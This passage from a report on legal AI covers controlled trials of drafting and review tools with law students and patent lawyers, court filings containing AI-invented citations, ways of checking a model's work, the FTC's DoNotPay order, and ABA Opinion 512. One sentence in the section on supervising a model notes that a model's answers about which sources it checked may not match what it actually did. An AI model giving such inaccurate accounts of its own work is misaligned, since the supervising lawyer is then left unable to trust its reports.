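| Complaint for a lawsuit | 3.14 → 3.31 | +0.29 | 161 → 122 | 24% |
| House-painting contract | 3.00 → 3.24 | +0.43 | 70 → 48 | 32% |
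| Employee handbook section | 3.20 → 3.26 | +0.17 | 37 → 29 | 21% |
| Memo advising a client | 2.92 → 2.85 | −0.10 | 244 → 216 | 12% |

All four time savings were statistically significant. Together, the assignments took about 8.5 hours without GPT-4 and 6.9 hours with it, a saving of 19%. The improvement in quality was statistically significant only for the contract, where it was about two-thirds of the difference between a B and a B+.

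This was the model whose bar exam result had made headlines a few months earlier. It helped most with a two-page contract whose main terms the assignment supplied. It did not measurably improve the quality of the memo, for which students had to read four cases and apply them to a client's product. The MBE is meant to test the application of legal rules to given facts, so one might have expected the memo to benefit most. The estimate for the memo is imprecise, though, and the data are compatible with a gain of up to 0.18 grade points.

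On the complaint and the contract, weaker students gained more from GPT-4 than stronger ones. Without GPT-4, students who scored one point higher on another assignment scored 0.66 points higher on the complaint, on average. With GPT-4, that difference shrank to 0.16 points. For the contract, it shrank from 0.56 to 0.19. Choi and colleagues found no such narrowing on the memo or the handbook section, but the handbook section had little gap to narrow, because students' other grades had almost no relationship with how well they did on it even without GPT-4. The time savings were similar for fast and slow workers.

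Before seeing any grades, the students ranked the four assignments by how much GPT-4 had helped, and their ranking matched the order of the actual gains. This is encouraging for law offices, where lawyers have to decide for themselves when to use a model.

The trial was small, and 22 students dropped out and were replaced from a waiting list. This could have upset the random assignment, although the final groups had almost identical first-semester grades. The participants were also students at a highly selective school who had volunteered for a study of AI, so they may have been more skilled and more comfortable with the technology than most young lawyers.

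### A reasoning model and a research tool

In the next major trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of tool that didn't exist or were rare in early 2023. One was o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. Michigan Law (2025) reports that 127 students from Michigan and Minnesota took part. (*Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, published by Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives the number as 137.) Each student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent.

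Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists the six assignments, meant to be typical of a lawyer's first or second year: an email to a client, a memo for a partner, an analysis of a complaint, a nondisclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate, and a persuasive letter about whether a covenant not to compete was enforceable. The graders again worked blind.

Both tools substantially improved quality on four of the six assignments, according to LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). Schwarcz and colleagues also report significant productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six. Productivity is output relative to time, so if quality had stayed the same, a 50% gain would mean finishing in a third less time (1 − 1/1.5), and a 130% gain would mean finishing in 57% less. On the same basis, the time savings in the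 GPT-4 trial amount to productivity gains of 13% to 47%.

The tools did especially well on two of the more complex assignments, the persuasive letter and the analysis of the complaint. In 2023, by contrast, GPT-4 helped least with the assignment that required the most analysis. The assignments differed between the trials, so some of the change may not be due to the tools.

Schwarcz and colleagues found that o1-preview deepened students' analysis and that Vincent did not add hallucinations (invented sources) to their work. vLex, which developed Vincent, went further in *Ready for Primetime* (2025), announcing that Vincent produced far fewer hallucinations than o1-preview and "even fewer than humans." Together, these accounts imply that o1-preview increased the number of hallucinations and Vincent left it about the same, which fits the results of the retrieval experiments.

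The claim that Vincent beat the unaided students deserves little weight. With 127 students, each condition produced about 254 pieces of work. If 2% of the unaided work, or five pieces, contained an invented source and a tool doubled that number to ten, the difference could easily be due to chance. A trial of this size can detect a tool that often invents sources, but it can't show that using a tool is as safe as working without one.

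### Patent lawyers over three months

The economist David Autor and six Google researchers recently tested a drafting tool on practicing lawyers. They followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months, and 91 completed every task (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). They gave 90 of the lawyers, chosen at random, access to InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool that could rewrite passages, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies in it (Park, 2026, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed summary in Korean). The other 43 worked with their usual legal software and no generative AI.

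About 10 days into the trial, and again after about 90 days, the lawyers received an inventor's notes and drawings for a fictional invention. They used these to draft a description and several claims, the sentences that define what a patent protects. Two lawyers from a separate firm graded each draft blind for qualities such as enforceability and technical accuracy.

Drafts written with InFlow scored 0.34 standard deviations higher in the first round and 0.38 in the second. These gains fall between those the students made with GPT-4 on the complaint and on the contract, but the comparison is loose because the two groups' scores have different spreads. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than senior lawyers, so the leveling seen among students also appeared among practicing lawyers.

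About 100 lawyers completed each drafting task, so the size of the gain is uncertain. With that few lawyers, a simple comparison between groups has a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 standard deviations, though adjusting for experience and law firm may narrow it. The graders also often disagreed, and their scores had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.59. Random disagreement widens the spread of scores, so a real improvement looks smaller when measured in standard deviations.

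Google paid for the trial, supplied the tool and is a client of all the participating firms. Outsiders graded the work blind, which limits how much these ties could have affected the scores. Dropouts probably didn't distort the comparison much, since 69% of the lawyers with InFlow and 67% of the others finished the last task.

### Help with reading a file

Lawyers also spend much of their time reading, and one trial found that the effect of AI help on reading depended on its form. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students worked from legal complaints. When AI had highlighted the important passages, students finished 30% faster with no measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone made no difference to speed or quality, and highlights with summaries saved less time than highlights alone. One likely reason is that careful readers have to check a summary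 against the text, whereas a highlight takes them straight to it.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for reviewing debt collection cases. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court may rule for the other side by default. Before that, court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each case file, which averages about 55 pages, against a list of legal requirements. The tool, which runs on GPT-4.1, recommends whether to mark each requirement as satisfied and quotes the passages it relied on.

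The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave a randomly chosen group the tool. Each student then reviewed 12 real files, with up to 10 minutes for each. Three research assistants had already checked every file, and the majority answer counted as correct.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with tool | Tool alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
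| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average, so students with the tool made almost half as many errors. They also spent 26% less time on each requirement. Accuracy rose most on requirements that involve searching many pages for a particular fact. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for other tasks where a person can check an answer faster than find it.

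The tool alone was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement. It averaged 92.7% across the table, and the students who used it averaged 93.7%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. So most of the improvement came from the tool. The students who used it corrected most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

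The average doesn't show how often the tool helped with the files that mattered most. Eleven of the reviewed files had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Unaided students caught eight and assisted students caught nine. In 18 files, the company had asked for more than its complaint allowed. The tool made a much bigger difference there, raising the number caught from 11 to 17. But assisted students also rejected a few more sound requests on this point, so the last row of the table hardly changes.

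### Working without the tool afterward

Lawyers could produce better documents with a tool but become less able to do or check the work themselves. Two trials in 2026 tested for this effect and got different results.

About 100 second- and third-year law students took part in a trial in Minnesota, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* names the researchers as Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz. They divided a legal project into three stages: synthesizing the sources, applying the rules and revising the analysis. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that students who used AI early produced better work more quickly. They also did better later in the project, after the researchers took the AI away. Schwarcz says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*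 that this surprised the researchers.

At the end of the patent trial, all the lawyers marked up a flawed patent application that a model had written, this time without using AI. They looked for mistakes such as needless use of "must" or "essential," which can narrow what a patent protects. Senior lawyers who had used InFlow for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that junior lawyers showed no average gain, but had more high scores and more low scores.

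The result for junior lawyers is very uncertain. As Park points out, only 24 of them completed this task, including seven in the group without AI. A simple comparison of 17 people with seven has a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations, so the data are compatible with a large gain or a large loss. The same calculation gives a margin of about 0.5 for the senior lawyers, so even their gain is somewhat uncertain.

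The results of the two trials are compatible. The Minnesota students stayed with one project, so a good early grasp of its sources would help them at every later stage, while the patent lawyers had to apply what they had learned to a new document. A law firm that hopes its junior lawyers will eventually supervise AI should care more about whether they can apply what they learn to new work, but there is very little data on this so far.

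### What the trials can support

These trials support level 3 claims for several specific tasks. With AI, lawyers or law students draft better patents, contracts and persuasive letters, and check court files against a fixed list more accurately, than they would without it. The support is strongest for speed, which improved in nearly every student trial that measured it. A benefit on one task may not carry over to another. In 2023, GPT-4 helped with a contract but had no measurable effect on the quality of a memo, even though the model and its exam score were the same for both tasks.

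In every trial, somebody had already gathered the facts. The students drafting the contract received its terms, the patent lawyers received the inventor's notes, and the students checking default judgments needed only the court's file. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a language model can help lawyers interview clients or investigate a case.

The measured time savings may also overstate what a firm would save. Students stopped when they felt ready to hand their work to a supervisor, so the measured times exclude the supervisor's review. GPT-4 saved students about 22 minutes on the contract, but the firm would have saved no time if GPT-4's wording had added 22 minutes to the review.

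The default judgment tool comes closest to a level 4 claim, since it did better alone than the students did. But a file is right only if all seven answers are right. If errors are independent, the figures in the table imply that the tool alone would get 59% of files completely right, students with the tool 63%, and unaided students 42%. Because errors tend to cluster, the true figures are probably higher, but unlikely to be high enough for a court to stop checking. Even a tool that makes many mistakes could still improve on current practice. The court's review lasts four minutes, and it had rejected none of 92 randomly chosen requests, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

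Law students aren't lawyers, and most of these assignments took a few hours or less. The patent trial lessens the first concern for one kind of drafting, but its graders also scored documents, and a better document doesn't always get the client a better result. An article on the website AI as Normal Technology argues that more advanced AI won't by default help people get the legal outcomes they want for less money, partly because legal disputes have two sides. If AI improves a landlord's letter and the tenant's reply equally, neither may end up better off, and both may pay for a longer argument.

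*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the registration of the patent trial, describes a planned second part in which Google's own patent counsel would grade real drafts without knowing whether the lawyers had used AI. Google is the client in that work, so its counsel's judgment is closer to a client outcome than a grade on a fictional invention. The researchers also planned to count how many rounds of review each draft needed, which would measure some of the work of checking.

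Developers have since replaced the models in all of these trials. Today's models would probably help more, but people's work doesn't necessarily improve in proportion to the model they use. The patent lawyers mainly used a model far newer than GPT-4, and their drafts improved by about as much as the students' contracts had.

A firm can run a trial of its current model by tossing a coin for each new file to decide whether the lawyer uses the model. It can also time the supervising lawyer's review. The firm would need about 100 files in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations.

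## Court filings and human checking

Every level 3 claim assumes that a lawyer checks the model's work. Researchers running a trial can train participants and time them. Court records come from ordinary practice, so they are better evidence of whether lawyers check the output when nobody is studying them.

### From *Mata v. Avianca* to Sullivan & Cromwell

In June 2023, three months after GPT-4's bar exam result made headlines, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline. They had filed a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT made up. Castel wrote, "A fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that other courts now quote this line to lawyers. The invented cases were not the only reason for the penalty. According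 to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, Castel found that the two had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court.

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm that advises OpenAI, can't blame such a mistake on not understanding a new program, as lawyers could in 2023. On April 9, 2026, it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, the partner Andrew Dietderich told the judge that the motion contained AI hallucinations. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, describes invented citations and misquoted authorities. The motion also misquoted the Bankruptcy Code. Dietderich listed about 40 corrections to the motion and related documents. People were wholly or partly responsible for some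 of the errors.

Sullivan & Cromwell already had rules meant to prevent AI errors in its filings. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) lists two compulsory training modules, records of who had completed them, and a manual that told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything." The firm also had a procedure for reviewing citations, whether or not anyone had used AI. The people who prepared the motion didn't follow the AI policy, and the citation review missed the errors, which the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found.

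Dietderich apologized to the court, took personal responsibility, and phoned the opposing lawyers to thank them. His firm filed a corrected motion and reread everything else it had filed in the case. It found more clerical errors but none that it attributed to AI.

An emergency motion gives reviewers little time, which may have contributed. A second reader adds little protection if the draft arrives too late to read. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which time was also short. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-invented authorities in a brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute.

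### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the list had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. The most recent detailed breakdown is Vaquill's from October 12, when 1,492 of the 2,184 entries came from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US entries (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The rest involved people such as expert witnesses and judges. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026.

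Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Many of these decisions contain only a warning. Of the 587 entries for US lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction.

Most entries don't identify the tool that produced the error. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the lawyer entries. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. One such product is CoCounsel, the assistant that a law firm called reliable in a 2023 headline because GPT-4 had passed the bar exam. In April 2026, after a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

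The database can't supply an error rate, because that requires knowing how many AI-assisted filings there are and how many of them contain errors. Before a mistake enters the database, the other side or the judge has to notice it, the judge has to write about it, and Charlotin has to find the decision. Some mistakes go unnoticed at first. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) reports that a Georgia judge ruled for a side that had apparently relied on fake citations, and that an appeals court later vacated the order. The 587 US entries imply about 1,200 filings by lawyers with hallucinated material if courts catch half of them, and more than 29,000 if courts catch one in fifty.

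Many invented references in scientific papers go unnoticed. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain about 147,000 invented ones. Journals and preprint sites had stopped only a fraction of them. Courts may catch more, since opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for mistakes, but many cases have no opposing lawyer.

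The number of AI-assisted filings is also uncertain. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides an earlier count of US entries by about 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023 and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. But the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports an analysis that detected AI-written text in 3.5% of the 2024 filings it covered and 18% of those from early 2026. Software that detects AI writing makes many mistakes, so these percentages are rough.

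For the same reason, the larger number of self-represented people in the database doesn't mean they make more mistakes per filing. Lou and Shin note that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer.

Charlotin thinks the problem is smaller than its publicity suggests: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." His worldwide count of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models. If AI use kept growing over that period, the number of cases per AI-assisted filing fell faster than the count.

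The latest figures will probably rise, though. The database gained 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, more than the 117 dated to the whole fourth quarter, so some of the additions are probably older decisions. The errors may also have become harder to spot. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court that said in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of the law, which take longer to detect than an invented case.

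### Six checks

"Verify everything" covers at least six different jobs.

| Check | What software can do | What a lawyer must do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Look up the citation | Search elsewhere for anything the database lacks | Seconds |
| It supports the statement | Compare quotations and flag doubtful descriptions | Read the passage in context | Minutes, or longer for a difficult case |
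| It is still good law | List later decisions that reject or limit it | Decide whether they affect this point | Minutes |
| It applies in this jurisdiction | Identify the court and state | Know whose law governs and which rulings bind this court | Usually quick |
| Nothing important is missing | Run more searches | Know the field and the client's aims | Open-ended |
| The facts match the file | Compare names, dates and amounts | Notice facts that are disputed or absent | Depends on the file |

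The first check is the easiest to automate. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers a free lookup tool, and developers can use its service to check every citation in a brief against the more than 18 million in its collection. A citation with no match may still be real, because no free database contains every decision.

Software can also help with the second check. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. Most of the excerpts came from federal appeals filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI. The best system was a GPT-5 agent that could search legal databases and the web.

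| Planted error | Share caught by the GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case doesn't support the statement | 84.0% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The agent did badly on page numbers because free databases often omit the official ones. It caught most misdescribed cases but missed one in six, which is a lot when a client's case depends on the point. These percentages also leave out false alarms. If a checker also flags half of the sound citations, the lawyer still has to read most of the cases.

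A lawyer can also correct an error that software could detect and leave a worse one in place. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the defendants pointed out invented quotations in a brief that the plaintiffs' lawyers had revised with AI. The lawyers filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, so a quotation checker would have passed the new version.

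For the third check, lawyers have long used citators, databases that track how later courts have treated each decision. Good ones require a paid subscription, though Free Law Project is building a free one. The fourth check is difficult when it isn't obvious which law applies. A speaker at a conference that ABA Journal covered warned that a model might offer case law that applies in San Antonio but not in El Paso, although both are in Texas.

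The last two checks need the most expertise because the error may not be something a checker can look up. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Every citation in such a brief can be correct, so a lawyer has to know the case to notice what was lost. Similarly, a letter can state the law of assigned leases correctly and still be wrong about the florist if nobody compared it with the form she signed, which is in the file.

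### The chance that an error survives

Even a low error rate adds up over a long brief. Suppose that a brief has 20 citations, each with a 3% chance of being wrong, and that the errors are independent. The chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

The 3% figure is hypothetical but plausible. When Liu and colleagues gave free versions of ChatGPT about 100 legal drafting tasks, GPT-5.1 made up 6.57% of its citations.

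A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors leaves each citation with a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The chance that the brief still contains an error is then 1 − 0.997²⁰, or about 6%. That is a large improvement, but a firm that files 100 such briefs a year would still file about six with a bad citation. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would cut the chance to 0.6% if the two reviewers' misses were independent. In practice, both will often miss the same errors, such as a subtle misreading of a difficult case.

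Courts come close to requiring that every citation in a filing be accurate. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer whose papers contained 23 fake citations told the judges that 90% of the citations were accurate. The judges were not persuaded, and the misconduct cost the lawyer $5,000.

Real errors also cluster. Cronkite News (2025) reports that a judge in an Arizona case found 12 of a brief's 19 citations "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported." For the same total number of errors, clustering means that fewer briefs contain any, but those briefs contain many. Such briefs are easy to catch, since a reviewer who picked five of those 19 citations at random would have found only sound ones about once in 550 tries. But if a brief has one bad citation out of 20, a spot check of five will miss it three times out of four. Spot checks are therefore useful for catching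 very bad briefs before filing, but they can't replace reading every source.

### When checking cancels the saving

A lawyer who researches her own brief has already read the cases by the time she cites them. With a model's draft, she has to read them afterward, and this extra work reduces the time saved. Suppose that a brief takes six hours to research and write by hand but only three with a model, a saving of 180 minutes. Searching for missing authorities and comparing the draft with the client's file takes another 30 minutes. If each of the 20 citations needs m extra minutes, the net saving is

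180 − 30 − 20m

If checking each citation takes three minutes, the lawyer saves an hour and a half by using the model. At seven and a half minutes per citation she saves no time, and at twelve she spends an hour and a half more than she would have without the model.

How much time a lawyer saves depends more on how long each check takes than on how fast the model writes. A link to the exact passage can replace a ten-minute search with a minute of reading. Running software first to catch citations to cases that don't exist saves the lawyer from spending time on them. Checking a renewal date takes almost no time when the model quotes the clause.

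Fines alone give lawyers a weak reason to spend time checking. The median fine is $3,000 among the US lawyer entries in Charlotin's database that record an amount. If courts caught one bad brief in ten, cutting the chance of an error from 46% to 6% would save about $120 in fines per brief on average (0.40 × 0.10 × $3,000). Many lawyers charge more than that for half an hour. Suspension or a lost client would cost a lawyer far more, but much of the harm from an undetected error falls on the client.

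### How well people catch a model's mistakes

The 90% catch rate is also invented, and there is little evidence about the real one because few researchers have planted mistakes in a model's legal work to see how many of them lawyers catch. The last task of the patent trial came close to doing this, but it mainly compared lawyers who had spent three months with an AI tool to lawyers who hadn't. Senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than those who hadn't, which is some evidence against the fear that regular use makes experienced people careless.

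The trial on default judgments is more informative about over-reliance, the tendency to accept a recommendation without enough scrutiny. The law students accepted some of the tool's wrong recommendations, but they also rejected some correct ones. The tool was wrong on about 7.3% of points, and the students corrected most of those errors, which alone should have raised accuracy by at least 3.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by only one percentage point, so the students must have wrongly overruled the tool on more than 2.6% of all points. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious might therefore make them accept fewer wrong recommendations but reject more correct ones.

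Those students knew they were in an experiment, and they had a fixed list of seven questions for each file. Ordinary review is less structured. Above the Law's Joe Patrice suspects that once a firm uses AI routinely, people start "taking a slightly lighter red pen" to the AI's drafts. This is an opinion, but it would explain how a firm with Sullivan & Cromwell's rules could miss so many errors.

If Patrice is right, a better model can lead to worse filings. Suppose a new model lowers the error rate from 3% to 1% per citation. Reviewers now encounter one mistake per 100 citations on average, instead of one per 33, and they grow less careful until they catch only 60% of errors, down from 90%. The chance that a citation is still wrong after review then rises from 0.3% to 0.4%, and the chance that a 20-citation brief contains an error rises from 6% to 8%.

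A firm can measure its catch rate by planting a few errors in drafts and counting how many of them reviewers find, as long as somebody removes the rest before filing. It can also estimate how many errors remain by having two people review the same drafts separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12 errors, or two-thirds. If she found two-thirds of all the errors, there were 15 in total (10 ÷ ⅔). Together the two found 14, so about one remains. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

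### Supervising a model like a junior lawyer

Lawyers have always signed work that other people drafted, and Clio argues that they must check AI's output just as they must check what a typist or a junior colleague gives them. Human drafters make mistakes too. In briefs from before the AI era, the GPT-5 agent that Liu and colleagues tested found more than ten errors that the writers had missed, including a wrong volume number and a misquoted phrase. An article in Above the Law argues that courts hardly ever punished lawyers for miscitations like these until AI drew attention to them.

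Comparing a model to a junior lawyer works well for responsibility, since a partner answers for the brief whether a junior or a model drafted it. The comparison is less useful for deciding how much checking is enough, because supervisors rely on signs of quality that a model's work doesn't provide. A junior who cites a case has almost always found it somewhere and usually read at least part of it, so her supervisor can reasonably concentrate on whether she understood it. A model can produce a perfectly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist, so the supervisor first has to confirm that the case is real, a check that juniors' work rarely needed. Careless research by a person also tends to come with careless writing, while a model's prose is usually polished whether or not the research is sound.

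A supervisor can also ask a junior lawyer which points she is unsure about and which cases she only skimmed. A model will answer the same questions, but its answers may not match what it did. The supervisor can check those answers more easily if the model is an agent that logs its searches, because the log shows which documents it opened.

Faster drafting also gives lawyers more to check. A partner who reviews one memo a day from a junior can read the main cases. If a model lets the same junior produce four memos a day, the partner has to review faster, hire help or check less. If the firm uses the model in place of the junior, the partner becomes the only person who reads the sources.

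A model is easier to supervise than a person in one respect, because a firm can test it on closed files before using it. The firm might learn, for example, that the model handles renewal dates reliably but conflicting authorities poorly. The results stop applying when the developer replaces the model, whereas a partner's knowledge of an associate builds up over years.

### People without a lawyer

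Someone who represents herself has to check the model's work without legal training. She can use a free tool to see whether a case exists, but the other checks require reading court opinions, knowing which courts matter, and recognizing what is missing. Lou and Shin argue that the people whose questions are most likely to cause a model to make errors are also the least able to notice them. A model may repeat a litigant's mistaken idea about the law and add a realistic citation, which makes the idea more convincing.

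So far, wider access to AI hasn't visibly improved self-represented people's results in federal court. According to eDiscovery Today's summary of a study by Levy and Shah, judges dismissed about 60% of their cases before AI tools became common and 63% afterward. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and fewer than 1% of these litigants won in both periods. The study compares the two periods rather than people with and without AI. If the tools led more people to file weak cases, they could have helped some litigants without raising the average. Still, these figures don't support a level 5 claim.

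## What regulators and courts require

Consumer protection law limits what a seller may claim about a legal AI product, and professional and court rules govern what a lawyer must do before using its output.

### The "robot lawyer" case

DoNotPay sold subscriptions, at one point for $36 every two months, for help with problems such as parking tickets and small claims, and called its service "the world's first robot lawyer." The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, charged the company with deceptive advertising. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, DoNotPay led customers to believe that the service applied the relevant law to their own situations and avoided pitfalls such as time limits for suing. Its website also quoted the *Los Angeles Times* as finding the robot's work "astonishingly similar" to a human lawyer's. The quote came from a high school student's opinion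 piece on a site where the newspaper lets young people post their work.

DoNotPay's service collected very few facts. Customers who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short phrase describing it. The chatbot then prompted them for questions and concerns, gave the same irrelevant reply to whatever they typed, and produced a half-page letter demanding money. The technology included a connection to ChatGPT, but even a model with a perfect exam score couldn't have helped customers when the chatbot didn't use their answers.

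The FTC also objected that DoNotPay had not tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not tested the accuracy of most of the documents and advice, and it had not hired any attorneys to do so.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not claim that its service operates like a human lawyer, or make any other claim about how well it performs, unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence" that the claim is true. That evidence must draw on the expertise of professionals in the field, be gathered and evaluated objectively by qualified people, and be of a kind the profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable. DoNotPay must also consider the rest of the relevant evidence.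 For five years after it last makes a claim, it must keep any test results or complaints that contradict the claim.

One commenter wanted the FTC to also require disclaimers about inaccurate legal advice. The FTC declined, replying that DoNotPay would need evidence for any claim about legal services before making it.

### An advertisement that cites a bar exam score

The order binds only DoNotPay, but the FTC can enforce the same law against other sellers, so the order's definition of evidence is a useful guide for them. Suppose a company advertises a chatbot to tenants with the line "Passed the bar exam with a top score." Taken literally, this is a level 1 claim. A carefully run exam could support it, provided the company tested the product it sells and not just the model inside.

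But the order also covers what an advertisement implies. Many tenants would take the line to mean that the chatbot can do what a person who passed the bar can do, which is a level 5 claim. The legal profession accepts the bar exam for licensing law graduates but has not generally accepted it as a test of software, which would weaken any defense based on the profession's acceptance of the exam.

The company would also have trouble meeting the requirement to consider all the relevant evidence. In November 2026, the best model on Legal Research Bench gave complete and properly sourced answers to only 56% of the questions. A company that knows this can't reasonably rely on an MBE score of 95% to claim that its chatbot does a lawyer's job.

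The company would have better evidence if housing lawyers graded the chatbot's advice on real tenants' questions. It could also advertise something narrower, such as the share of answers about repairs that the lawyers judged correct.

An advertisement aimed at law firms is less likely to mislead, because lawyers know what the bar exam contains. But they can still read too much into it, as Fisher Phillips did with CoCounsel.

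### Opinion 512

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest association of US lawyers, publishes model rules of professional conduct that most states have adopted in some form. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains how those rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators can discipline lawyers who break the underlying rules.

The duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do, but they don't have to become experts. How much of the output they must check depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read every contract if she has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller group of the documents and found them accurate. That comparison is a simple task-specific evaluation,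 and an MBE score would be a poor substitute because it doesn't measure how often the tool leaves something out of a summary.

Confidentiality depends more on the product than on the model's ability, because two products built on the same model, with the same exam score, may store and use clients' information very differently. Some tools learn from what users type and could reveal one client's information in an answer to someone else. The ABA says that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into such a tool, and that standard wording in an engagement letter isn't enough.

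Law firm managers must set clear policies on AI and make sure people receive training, and supervising lawyers must make sure their staff follow the rules. Sullivan & Cromwell had policies and training but still filed invented citations.

The duty of candor forbids lawyers to make false statements to a court, so they must check a model's citations and correct any errors. The ABA's Model Rules also require them to disclose controlling decisions that directly contradict their client's position, if the other side hasn't. But this requirement applies only to decisions the lawyer knows about. A lawyer who misses a decision because a model's research was incomplete might therefore satisfy this rule and still violate the duty of competence.

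A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for writing the prompt and reviewing the draft, but not for the time AI saved. In the 2023 trial with GPT-4, the average time for the house-painting contract fell from 70 minutes to 48. At $300 an hour, the client's bill would fall from $350 to $240. Even a flat fee may become unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. Lawyers generally can't bill a client for learning to use a tool that they will also use for other clients.

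State bar associations have also issued guidance. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, cover many of the same duties and include a separate guideline on AI that records, transcribes and summarizes conversations. This guideline is relevant to fact-gathering because an AI summary of a client interview could omit a remark that decides the case.

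### Court rules in late 2026

Lawyers are already responsible for what they file. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious case for changing it. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dropped a plan for a separate AI rule after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on Reuters, describes that decision and a newer proposal from the Tenth Circuit in Denver.

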